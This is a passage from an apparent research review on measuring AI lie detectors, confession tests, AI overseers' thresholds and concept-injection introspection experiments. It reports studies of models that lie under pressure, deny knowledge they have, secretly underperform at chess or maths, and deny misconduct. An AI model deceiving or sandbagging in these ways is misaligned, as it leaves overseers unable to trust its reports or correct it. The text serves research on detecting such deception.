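The activation probe follows a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported that it caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code.

The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the average that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. Setting the threshold from reply averages lowered the hit rate to 73.2%, so more than 1% of ordinary replies must have exceeded the original threshold.

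The correction changed only the threshold, so it would not have changed AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as which layer the probe reads, could greatly change the hit rate.

### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. It also sets each detector's threshold so that the detector flags 1% of Alpaca replies. At those thresholds, probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions had balanced accuracies near chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere.

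Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained a probe by the benchmark's recipe but read it from the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. On the hardest dataset, its AUROC was 0.936, yet it flagged none of the 139 lies at the preset threshold. A strict threshold alone is unlikely to explain this, because a detector with that AUROC would catch about 43% of lies at a true 1% false-alarm rate, assuming equal spreads in the scores of honest and deceptive replies. More likely, replies in this dataset, honest or not, scored lower than ordinary replies, so even the lies fell below the threshold.

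The AUROC of 0.936 may also overstate how well the probe detects lying. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, while most honest answers claimed knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest answers that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On these, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, not far above 0.733, the upper end of the range for random directions in the model's activations.

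Balanced accuracy can hide the same problem. Another of their detectors scored 0.91 on the full dataset, but it flagged 95% of honest denials as lies. These errors barely lowered its score because only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials.

Some of the benchmark's labels are also in doubt. In a related dataset, Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the benchmark's reference answers, and the results conflicted with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. If all the disputed labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77.

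### Kinds of lie the detector has not seen

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC over accuracy because a detector with poorly calibrated probabilities might look inaccurate only because of its threshold, which cannot explain a low AUROC. For this study, part of an Anthropic research programme, they collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open models in 12 settings, such as flattering a user's mistaken opinion or pretending to be bad at chess. They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied.

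Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it covered, but only to 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking the untrained model. If the scores for lies and honest statements are equally spread, even the best threshold would then give a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.68. Detectors seemed to learn the surface form of a lie. Training on one kind of denied ability helped them detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

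Larger models sometimes did better without training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it about the lies. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked about themselves, but the prompts also differed in other ways, including their definitions of lying.

These figures also depend on uncertain labels. Hopkins and colleagues first labeled a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted what the model had said without pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the examples with fuller information, it changed about 25% of the labels.

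Better detectors can recover some of the lost discrimination. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested a new probe on the Qwen3.6 versions of all seven types of organism from Cooney and colleagues. The probe reads six layers and many tokens at once, and was trained on up to 163,016 varied transcripts. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. The two studies used different questions and honest answers, so the comparison is not exact. Still, missing evidence in the models cannot fully explain the earlier drop on trained lies.

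The new probe still performed poorly on one organism, which secretly underperforms in maths. With a follow-up question about truthfulness, the probe had an AUROC of 0.63 and caught 5% of the organism's lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the organism underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such an example, the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal, in which case its denials are not lies.

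### When longer explanations move an overseer's threshold

Judge models have their own threshold, which is how much evidence they require before giving a rating such as 8 out of 10. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the material an AI overseer reads can move this threshold. Five models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, a task that involved detecting errors rather than lies. Every flawed recommendation broke one of the user's requirements, and a visible customer review always revealed the problem.

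The researchers varied only the account of how an assistant had supposedly reached its recommendation. It could be absent, short or detailed, or it could add an explicit claim to have double-checked one requirement, which was false if the recommendation was flawed. These accounts came from templates and were not a model's real reasoning. Here a hit is a rejected error and a false alarm is a rejected correct recommendation:

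| Account | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with extra claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

More detailed accounts made the overseers more suspicious, moving their criterion towards rejection while d′ stayed roughly the same. The evidence that d′ did not change is much weaker than the evidence that false alarms rose, because the overseers caught nearly every error. Of the roughly 285 flawed recommendations in each row, they missed four with no account and none with a detailed one. Two misses in the "detailed" row would have reduced its d′ to about 2.1.

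The size of the shift depended on the model. False alarms rose from 58% to 96% for a Qwen model, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Claude models, when the most elaborate account was given instead of none. Some false alarms occurred because the reviews did not state which restaurant they described. Labelling the reviews reduced false alarms for every overseer, but the rate still rose with more detailed accounts for the three non-Claude models.

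The Qwen model's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so ignoring low-confidence verdicts would not remove its false alarms. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations, the detailed account is worth including only if a miss is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

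Judges of lying haven't been tested for this, but if they react the same way, a fixed cutoff could produce more false alarms for models that give longer explanations.

### Choosing a threshold without labelled lies

AUROC shows how well a detector could do with a suitable threshold, which is useful for comparing detectors. Someone auditing a new model still has to choose that threshold, usually without any labelled lies. They can set a false-alarm rate using only honest replies, if those resemble the replies the detector will judge, but they can't use honest replies to estimate how many lies the detector will catch.

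Al Zami and colleagues measured the effect of using different honest replies to set the threshold. Averaged over five Liars' Bench datasets for Llama-3.3-70B, the probe that followed the benchmark's recipe caught 28% of lies at the Alpaca threshold. Resetting the threshold on each dataset to flag 1% of its own honest answers raised this to 32%, and balanced accuracy rose only from 0.63 to 0.65. Allowing 10% false alarms raised the share of lies caught to 66%, which implies a balanced accuracy of 0.78. For this probe, the strict limit on false alarms lowered balanced accuracy far more than the choice of honest replies did.

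A different detector, designed to detect whether the model knows an answer, flagged 23% of honest answers at the threshold meant to flag 1%. Users therefore cannot assume that a preset threshold will produce the intended false-alarm rate.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got some better results with thresholds set at a 5% false-alarm rate on honest examples from their training data. They tested these thresholds on models developed in China that sometimes give false answers on political subjects. On the Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, their main probe caught at least 86% of the false answers and flagged at most 4% of the truthful ones. On the smallest Qwen model, which has 2 billion parameters, it flagged most of the truthful answers too. A simpler probe caught only 17% of false answers from another model, Kimi K3, although its AUROC there, computed from a slightly different score,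 was at least 0.98.

Balanced accuracy at a preset threshold is closer than AUROC to what a user would experience, but it weights the two error rates equally. Suppose 2% of statements are lies and a detector has an AUROC of 0.75. At a true false-alarm rate of 1%, it would catch 8.5% of lies, about 15% of its flags would be correct, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.54. With a looser threshold and a 13% false-alarm rate, it would catch 43% of lies, but only about 6% of its flags would be correct, and its balanced accuracy would rise to 0.65. An overseer with little time to investigate might reasonably prefer the stricter threshold despite its lower balanced accuracy.

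## Asking models about states planted inside them

Concept injection avoids some of the uncertainty about what model organisms believe. A researcher directly changes a model's internal activity, then asks the model whether it noticed anything. The researcher knows which trials contain a change and uses the same text without the change as a control.

### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It relies on activations, the numbers that a model computes for each token at each of its layers. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, followed much the same procedure with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B:

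1. Ask the model about a concept, such as bread, and record its activations at one layer.
2. Do the same for 100 unrelated words and subtract their average. The result is a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
4. On an injected trial, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer. On a clean trial, add nothing.
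5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A yes counts as a hit on an injected trial and as a false alarm on a clean one. In Lindsey's study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20% of injected trials, with almost no false alarms.

Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a vector for bread makes a model more likely to produce the word "bread" whatever the question is. A "yes" when the model is asked whether it received an injection is more interesting, because the vector has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection. Most of the dispute is therefore about that answer.

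### The objection that injection pushes every answer towards yes

Victor Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, repeated a simplified version of the test on small open models, mainly Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model. The model always denied detecting a thought when nothing was injected, but sometimes answered yes when the injection was strong enough. Under the same injections, it also sometimes answered yes to a control question, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

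Lindsey had also used control questions and reported no increase in yes answers. Godet objects that an injection can push the model toward yes without noticeably changing the rate of yes answers, and measures the yes–no margin instead. This margin is the model's logit (raw score) for "yes" minus its logit for "no", just before it answers. If these are the only possible answers, the probability of a yes is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)). A push of 3 logits raises that probability from 27% to 88% if the margin starts at −1, but only from 0.005% to 0.09% if it starts at −10. A control question with an obvious answer may therefore get no more yes answers even if the injection pushes it as hard as the detection question.

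As the injection into the Mistral model got stronger, the margins on the two questions rose in the same pattern. They crossed zero at different strengths, so at some strengths the model answered yes about the injected thought and no about the sum, which could be mistaken for detection. Godet suggests that any large disturbance makes a model less confident in its answers and so moves a strongly negative margin towards zero. Random vectors had a similar effect.

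A reader tried the test on two Gemma 2 models. The models' answers to the two questions differed clearly with a vector for "sandwich" but much less with one for "water".

Signal detection theory does not settle this dispute by itself. If an injection biases the model toward saying yes, it does so only on injected trials, so it raises the hit rate without raising the false alarm rate. This bias increases d′, the measure of sensitivity, even though the model may have detected nothing. Researchers can use clean trials to check whether the model also says yes without an injection, and control questions to check whether the injection makes it say yes regardless of the question.

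Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 3, which had no training as an assistant, claimed to detect a thought about as often whether or not one had been injected. It did so on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. The version trained as an assistant did so on 38% and 0%, respectively.

### One small model, two kinds of question

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) applied the margin test to Llama-3.1-8B. They injected ten concepts at eight layers and five strengths, always at the tokens of a single sentence. They counted a detection whenever the margin rose above its level without an injection, which corrects for the model's normal preference for answering no. By this rule, the model detected 97.3% of the strongest injections at the first layer.

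The margin on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" rose by almost the same amount, 3.22 logits compared with 3.19 for the detection question. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts differed by an average of 0.01 logits and had a correlation of 0.999. Hahami and colleagues conclude that a general push towards yes entirely explains the apparent detection.

The 97.3% is also not how often the model said yes. A rise of 3.19 from the clean margin of −3.96 leaves it at −0.77, so the typical answer would still have been no.

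They then asked questions where a push towards answering yes would not help. The model read ten sentences, one of which had received an injection, and had to complete a statement with that sentence's number. It was correct up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread, 88% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9. When two sentences received injections of different strengths, the model picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities appeared only with injections at early layers.

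These tasks remove the bias towards yes but may allow another. In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads (components that draw on earlier tokens) in the layer just after the injection shifted their attention most towards the injected sentence. The model might therefore favour that sentence's number in answer to any question about the list. The experiment controls for the content and position of the sentences but not for this possible bias. A suitable control would be to ask an unrelated question under the same injection, such as which sentence is the saddest.

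### What the correlation of 0.999 supports

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report the same correlation and use it to argue that yes-or-no detection is "fundamentally confounded" in small models. They train models to locate injected sentences instead.

The better evidence that the model reacts equally to both questions is the difference between the shifts in the detection and control margins, which averaged −0.006 logits with a standard deviation of 0.033. A high correlation is not enough, because the correlation would be perfect even if the detection margin always moved twice as far as the control margin.

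That evidence covers one model, Llama-3.1-8B, before any fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning made yes-or-no answers more reliable. The layers, strengths and results match those in *Detecting the Disturbance*, so the figure appears to come from the same experiment rather than a replication. Godet's results extend the objection to several other small models, but the mixed results from Gemma 2 suggest that it may not hold for all of them.

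The two margins also agree surprisingly closely for such different questions. In the earlier paper, injections from layer 16 onwards left both margins about 0.4 logits below their clean levels, although detection at those layers was at chance by the adjusted measure. An injection with no effect should have left both margins at their clean levels, so some of the agreement may come from how the researchers measured those levels.

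The fine-tuning raised the smallest model's accuracy at locating the sentence from 9.6% to 60.6%, averaged over layers and strengths. The researchers report that the gain carried over to comparing strengths, where accuracy rose from 30.2% to as much as 52.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the trained model was on average barely better than chance at this comparison, although it reached 100% in the best settings.

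### Clear questions, confusing questions and better instructions

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers injected the vector while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text was fixed, and removed it before asking about an injected thought. The answer therefore had to depend on traces in the model's cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text.

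They also asked several kinds of control questions. With the instructions that accurately described the injection, the probability of a yes shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious yes or no answer. It shifted by up to 8.0 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift on the detection question was 39.1 points, but with some instructions the shift was larger on the confusing questions.

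Godet's objection applies to the small shifts on obvious questions. The 39.1-point shift is equivalent to a push of about 4.4 logits, which would raise the probability of a yes to only 0.14% on a question with a margin of −11. Confusing questions are a better test because they start closer to the threshold. Their large shifts suggest that injection has some general effect on uncertain answers.

Random vectors of the same size are a stronger control. Over 16 sets of instructions, they raised the probability of a "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. This conflicts with Godet's result for random vectors, but the experiments used different models, and Godet injected the vectors at a different place, the last token before the answer.

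The instructions had a large effect. In one condition, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier internal states. The rates below are average probabilities of a yes over nine concepts, and d′ and c follow from them by the usual formulas:

| Instructions | Clean | Injected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.13 | +2.81 |
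| With the document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 2.15 | +1.33 |

The document lowered the criterion, but this cannot account for most of the change. If d′ had stayed at 0.13 while false alarms rose to 0.8%, the hit rate would have been only about 1.1%, so sensitivity must have grown too. The starting d′ is imprecise, since rounding alone allows any value from 0 to about 0.27, but that hardly affects the comparison.

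The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B. It raised the probability of a yes on clean trials to 97% and lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. These figures imply that the probability of a yes on injected trials was about 73%, which gives a d′ of about −1.3. The injection made a yes less likely, as would happen if a disturbance weakened whatever answer the model was confident in.

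Instructions can also be effective without being accurate. The Qwen model reached its highest balanced accuracy, 84%, when given meaningless Latin filler followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A model could answer that question from the lingering effect of the concept itself, without detecting any interference.

In a separate task, the Qwen model had to pick the injected concept's number from a shuffled list of nine. With the document, its choices carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. With the best instructions, they carried 1.66. A bias towards answering yes cannot produce this result. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the choices from a layer just before the output, where the signal was strongest, and excluded the option of no injection. The result shows that information about the concept persists,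 but not that the model recognises it as an injected thought.

### Detection without identification

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought on 53.9% of injected trials and Llama on 31.7%. Neither named the right concept on more than 14% of trials at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple".

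The models' wrong guesses tended towards common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had read the content of the injection, these guesses should have been related to it instead. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen claimed detection about as often but mentioned the right concept much less at later layers. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and that correct names come mostly from the vector's continuing influence on the answer.

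Their margin test is evidence against a general push toward yes in these larger models. Injection mostly lowered the model's internal likelihood of yes relative to no on ordinary questions whose correct answer was no, but raised it on the detection question, even in trials where the model answered no.

Control questions that resembled the detection question produced many more false yeses. Qwen was told that a researcher could give it hands it could feel and would do so on half of the trials. In 29% of trials with an injection, it said it had such hands. When asked in the same format whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3% of trials with an injection and always said no without one.

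The sensitivity estimate depends on which of these rates serves as the false-alarm rate. If the hit rate is the 53.9% from Qwen's best layer, d′ is about 0.65 against the hands question and 1.08 against the cow question. These values are rough because the hit rate is an average over five strengths, while the control rates are for the strongest. Qwen made no false claims in 30 clean trials, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%, so d′ against the clean trials could be as low as 1.4 or well above 3.

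Lederman and Mahowald also asked models that had received an injection whether another model had received one. At many layers, the models said yes about as often as when asked about themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the layers where the rates differed as evidence of direct access to internal states. They have since lost confidence in this because the models also rarely said yes at those layers when asked longer questions about themselves, so the length of the question may explain much of the gap.

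| Study | Model | Effect of injection on control questions | Evidence beyond a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godet | Mistral 22B | Same pattern as on the detection question | None in this test |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Almost exactly the same as on the detection question | Locates the sentence up to 88% of the time |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B | Tiny on obvious questions, large on confusing ones | Up to 1.66 of 3.17 bits about the concept |
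| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Small on most plain questions, large on similarly worded ones | Names the concept on at most 14% of trials |

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The studies used models of very different sizes, injected states at different points in the text, and chose control questions that differed in how likely the model was to answer yes before any injection.

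### What counts as a clean trial

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but the researchers didn't alter its activations. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When a manipulated prompt was added as a third option, the model did little better than chance. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection.

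If these trials count as clean, the false-alarm rate is much higher than the rate on ordinary clean trials. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anything irregular, without special access to their own activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a manipulated prompt also changes a model's internal states, so the model may have detected a real change but mistaken its source.

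### More sensitivity or a lower threshold?

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside Gemma 3. They found features (recurring patterns of activity) in later layers that favour answering no by default. An injected concept activates other features that suppress these, which allows the model to answer yes.

They also found pairs of concepts for which the difference between the two vectors led to detection whether it was added or subtracted. If detection depended on a single direction that favours yes, reversing the vector should have prevented it. This is good evidence against a simple yes vector, but weaker evidence against Godet's proposal that a large enough disturbance in any direction weakens a confident no. The question is how far the same features also suppress a yes when the model is asked whether 1+1=3.

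In another experiment, Macar and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make it less inclined to refuse requests. Hits rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0.0% to 7.3%. They take this as a sign that the model can detect more than it normally reports.

After the change, d′ was 1.81. Before it, d′ has no finite value, because z(0) is minus infinity. It depends on the true false-alarm rate behind the observed 0%:

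| True false-alarm rate before | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.81 |
| 0.12% | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| 0.1% | 1.85 | 1.81 |

Sensitivity rose if the true false-alarm rate was 0.5%, but if the rate was about 0.12% (one clean trial in 850), sensitivity did not change and the model only became more biased toward saying yes. Standard corrections for zero rates would give an estimate, but it would depend on the number of clean trials. Ruling out a rate above 0.12% with 95% confidence would take about 2,600 clean trials with no yes answers.

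The criterion fell in either case, from around 2 to 0.55. The gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate grew from about 11 percentage points to 56.5, but that gap also depends on the threshold.

The 0% also applies only to the prompts that Macar and colleagues used, which numbered the trials from 1 to 10. Some numbers outside that range reliably caused false alarms. "Trial 30", for example, led the model to report a thought about apples. More samples from the same ten prompts would give a more precise estimate for those prompts, but would not show how often the model makes false claims in general.

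The comparison is also harder to interpret because the evidence probably varies much more on injected trials than on clean ones. At a higher injection strength, the unaltered model detected 55 of 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. Unequal variance would inflate d′ for the unaltered model because it is stricter about reporting an injection. Discrimination could therefore have improved even if d′ is the same before and after the alteration.

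## The evidence beneath a yes or no answer

If a model always says yes, its answers carry no information, but its yes–no margin (the score for "yes" minus the score for "no") may still be higher when yes is right. The model says yes whenever the margin is above zero, so its answers don't show how far above zero the margin is.

### A model that always said yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-0.6B logical premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change, usually an added or removed negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

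The model's margins were all above zero, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations, but they were usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. These figures imply that the model gave YES a probability of about 97% for a typical valid conclusion and 93% for a typical invalid one. A probe on the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.96, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training.

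Subtracting one constant, about 2.9 logits, from every margin raised accuracy to 81%. Villuri and colleagues fitted the constant on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, for each structure in turn. No other threshold would have done much better. If the margins are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to a d′ of 1.7 and a best possible accuracy of about 80%.

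Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to about 82%. AUROC hardly changed (0.880 before and 0.893 after), so the examples mainly moved the threshold. When the model could reason in writing first, accuracy reached 90%, which is higher than any threshold on the original margins could have produced, so the reasoning must have improved the evidence.

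The offset depended on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). A constant fitted to one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with similar offsets, but only 63% to 75% where the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

Some of the evidence had little to do with logic. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 even when the model read the conclusions without the premises, because many of the invalid conclusions were implausible in themselves. But the model also used the premises. When the invalid conclusions kept the same words but swapped their roles, the probe reached 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

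### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance:

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of a probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | A fitted constant or worked examples |
| Misdirected readout | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the activations directly |
| No evidence found | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither of these |

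The margin shows whether the threshold is misplaced. If the margin is uninformative, the probe shows whether the evidence is absent or exists but does not reach the answer because the readout is misdirected. Qwen3-0.6B's main problem on the logic questions was a misplaced threshold, but the gap of 0.08 between its probe and its margin suggests that the readout also lost some evidence. The gap was only about 0.01 in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

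The same small model also answered YES to every question about whether a series of moves on a grid ended at a given position. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so both were close to chance. For two or three moves, they reached 0.59 and 0.70. A low probe score does not prove that evidence is absent, since these probes can detect only linear patterns.

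A margin can also rank cases backwards. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of words, its margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 in one arrangement. Adding a constant to the margin cannot correct a reversed ranking, and Laubrock raises the same objection to attributing every gap between evidence and answers to a misplaced threshold.

Researchers could apply the same test to a model that denies all misconduct by comparing its margins in guilty and clean cases. A high AUROC would mean that the margins contain usable evidence despite the denials. Villuri and colleagues tested only logic and grid questions, on models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown how often this happens with confessions.

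### Four reasons for a yes

A fitted constant corrects an offset without explaining it. A model may say yes too often for at least four reasons, and only the last concerns how much evidence it requires:

| Reason | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Preference for the word "yes" | Replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels |
| Preference for the position of "yes" among the options | Swap the order of the options |
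| Tendency to agree with the question or the user | Reverse what the question or the user asserts |
| Low threshold on the evidence | Check whether the leniency survives all the other changes |

Qwen3-0.6B still answered YES every time when the options were swapped, so their order does not explain its bias. Villuri and colleagues also negated the question, so that YES meant the conclusion did not follow. A model that accepted weak arguments should then have answered mostly NO. Qwen3-0.6B still answered mostly YES, and 32 of its 40 NO answers were wrong. Its bias therefore came from a preference for the word YES or a tendency to agree, not from a low standard for validity.

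### Reversing the question

Dong and colleagues measure this kind of reversal with their FLIPACT test. Each question describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. A fixed rule scores the evidence from −3 to +3 by how much closer the tool would bring conditions to normal. The model's threshold is the score at which it says yes half the time, so a positive threshold means it is reluctant to endorse the tool.

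Let t be the threshold on the evidence itself and b the strength of the preference for "no", in the same units. When yes endorses the tool, a preference for "no" raises the evidence needed:

first threshold = t + b

The reversed question asks, for example, whether using the tool is a mistake. Now "no" endorses the tool, so the same preference lowers the evidence needed:

second threshold = t − b

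The average of the two thresholds is t, and half their difference is b. These are some of the results, averaged over three reversed wordings, with the second threshold calculated from the published t and b:

| Model | First threshold | Second threshold | t | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +3.57 | −4.41 | −0.42 | +3.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.37 | −2.72 | +0.32 | +3.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
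| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

Thresholds beyond ±3 lie outside the range of the scores, so only their direction is reliable. The first four models seemed reluctant to endorse tools but were mainly biased toward the word "No". They answered yes to 15% to 20% of the original questions, and usually to 9% to 26% of the reversed ones. Phi-4 answered yes to 36% of the original questions and to most of the reversed ones, so it was consistently reluctant to endorse tools. The other 12 of the 16 models tested, including phi-4, remained reluctant after the correction for b.

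As a check, Dong and colleagues applied the method to a model that returns a probability instead of a word. Its b was −0.20, with a margin of error of 0.24, so the method did not falsely detect a preference where none was possible.

The same arithmetic works for the criterion c of a confession test. Suppose a model answers yes to "Did you cheat?" in 30% of guilty cases and 5% of clean ones. Asked "Did you complete the task honestly?", it answers no in 80% of guilty cases and 40% of clean ones. Its d′ is about 1.1 for both questions, but c is +1.08 for the first and −0.29 for the second. This gives a t of about +0.40 and a b of +0.69, so most of the apparent reluctance to confess on the first question is a preference for answering "no".

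The method assumes that b is the same for both wordings and that the model interprets the reversal correctly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points between ways of negating the same question, such as "incorrect" and "not correct", so using several reversed wordings is safer than using one.

The b in FLIPACT also combines several biases. Both versions of the prompt include "Answer Yes or No", so b can't separate a preference for the word "No" from a preference for the last option. A tendency to agree with the question would lower b, because the model would answer yes to both versions.

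### Which answer models prefer

Braun looked for acquiescence but instead reported a bias towards "no", and only in English, with no clear pattern in German or Polish. But the published English counts for the two opposite wordings, when compared, suggest a bias towards "yes".

A consistent model would say yes to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so its yes rates for the two questions should add up to 100%. The total is between 120% and 130% for four of the five models, an excess of yes answers, and 98% for GPT-4o.

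The conclusions differ because Braun compared how often each model answered no with how often it chose the second option in a neutral either-or question. When the question is "Do you disagree?", answering no means choosing the first option, which all five models chose more often in the neutral question, so a consistent model would have answered no even more often than Braun observed. The extra yes answers may reflect acquiescence, or the models may have had trouble with the word "disagree".

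The direction of the bias can change with the questions. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open models from four families on two sets of general-knowledge questions. Without examples in the prompt, all four families leaned towards yes on one set, and three leaned towards no on the other. A correction constant estimated from each set's own questions removed nearly all the bias, but one based on the model's preference when it had no question to answer often overcorrected. Villuri and colleagues tried a correction that also ignored the content of the questions, and it raised accuracy only to 56%.

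Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, found a more uniform pattern in eight recent models. They asked the models about the same moral stories in up to six languages, with opposite wordings such as "wrong" and "right". In all 48 combinations of model and language, the answers leaned towards "no", which lowered the share of yes answers by 11 percentage points on average.

They also tested negative questions, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The opening yes or no conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 31% of cases, compared with 3% for plain questions. A confession test that asked "Didn't you cheat?" and scored only the first word could therefore misclassify many replies.

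### Separating word, position and agreement

When a question ends with "answer yes or no", a model that prefers "no" could be favoring the word, favoring the last option or rejecting the claim in the question. To separate these explanations, Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, asked models about 20 moral dilemmas, varying whether the question was about approval or opposition, which answer came first and how the answers were labeled.

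An early version of the study measured bias on a scale from −1 to +1, where negative values mean a bias toward "no". A Claude Sonnet model scored −0.32, with −0.18 from preferring the last option and −0.14 from preferring the word "no". A Claude Haiku model scored −0.86, with −0.33 from position and −0.53 from the word. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models scored close to zero.

Neutral labels, which replace "yes" and "no" with arbitrary symbols, test whether a model favours the affirmative verdict itself rather than just the word "yes". The early version found almost no preference for the affirmative verdict in any leading model, but the revised version found it in some newer models. GPT-5.6-Luna's apparent bias was only −0.08, but its preference for the affirmative verdict was +0.42. Reversing the question and swapping the options would not have revealed this preference.

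These preferences have the most effect when the evidence is nearly balanced. Huang found that they disappeared on dilemmas where a model's view was firm, so a low bias score may only mean that the questions were easy. A confession test made up of blatant cases could miss a preference that matters in doubtful ones.

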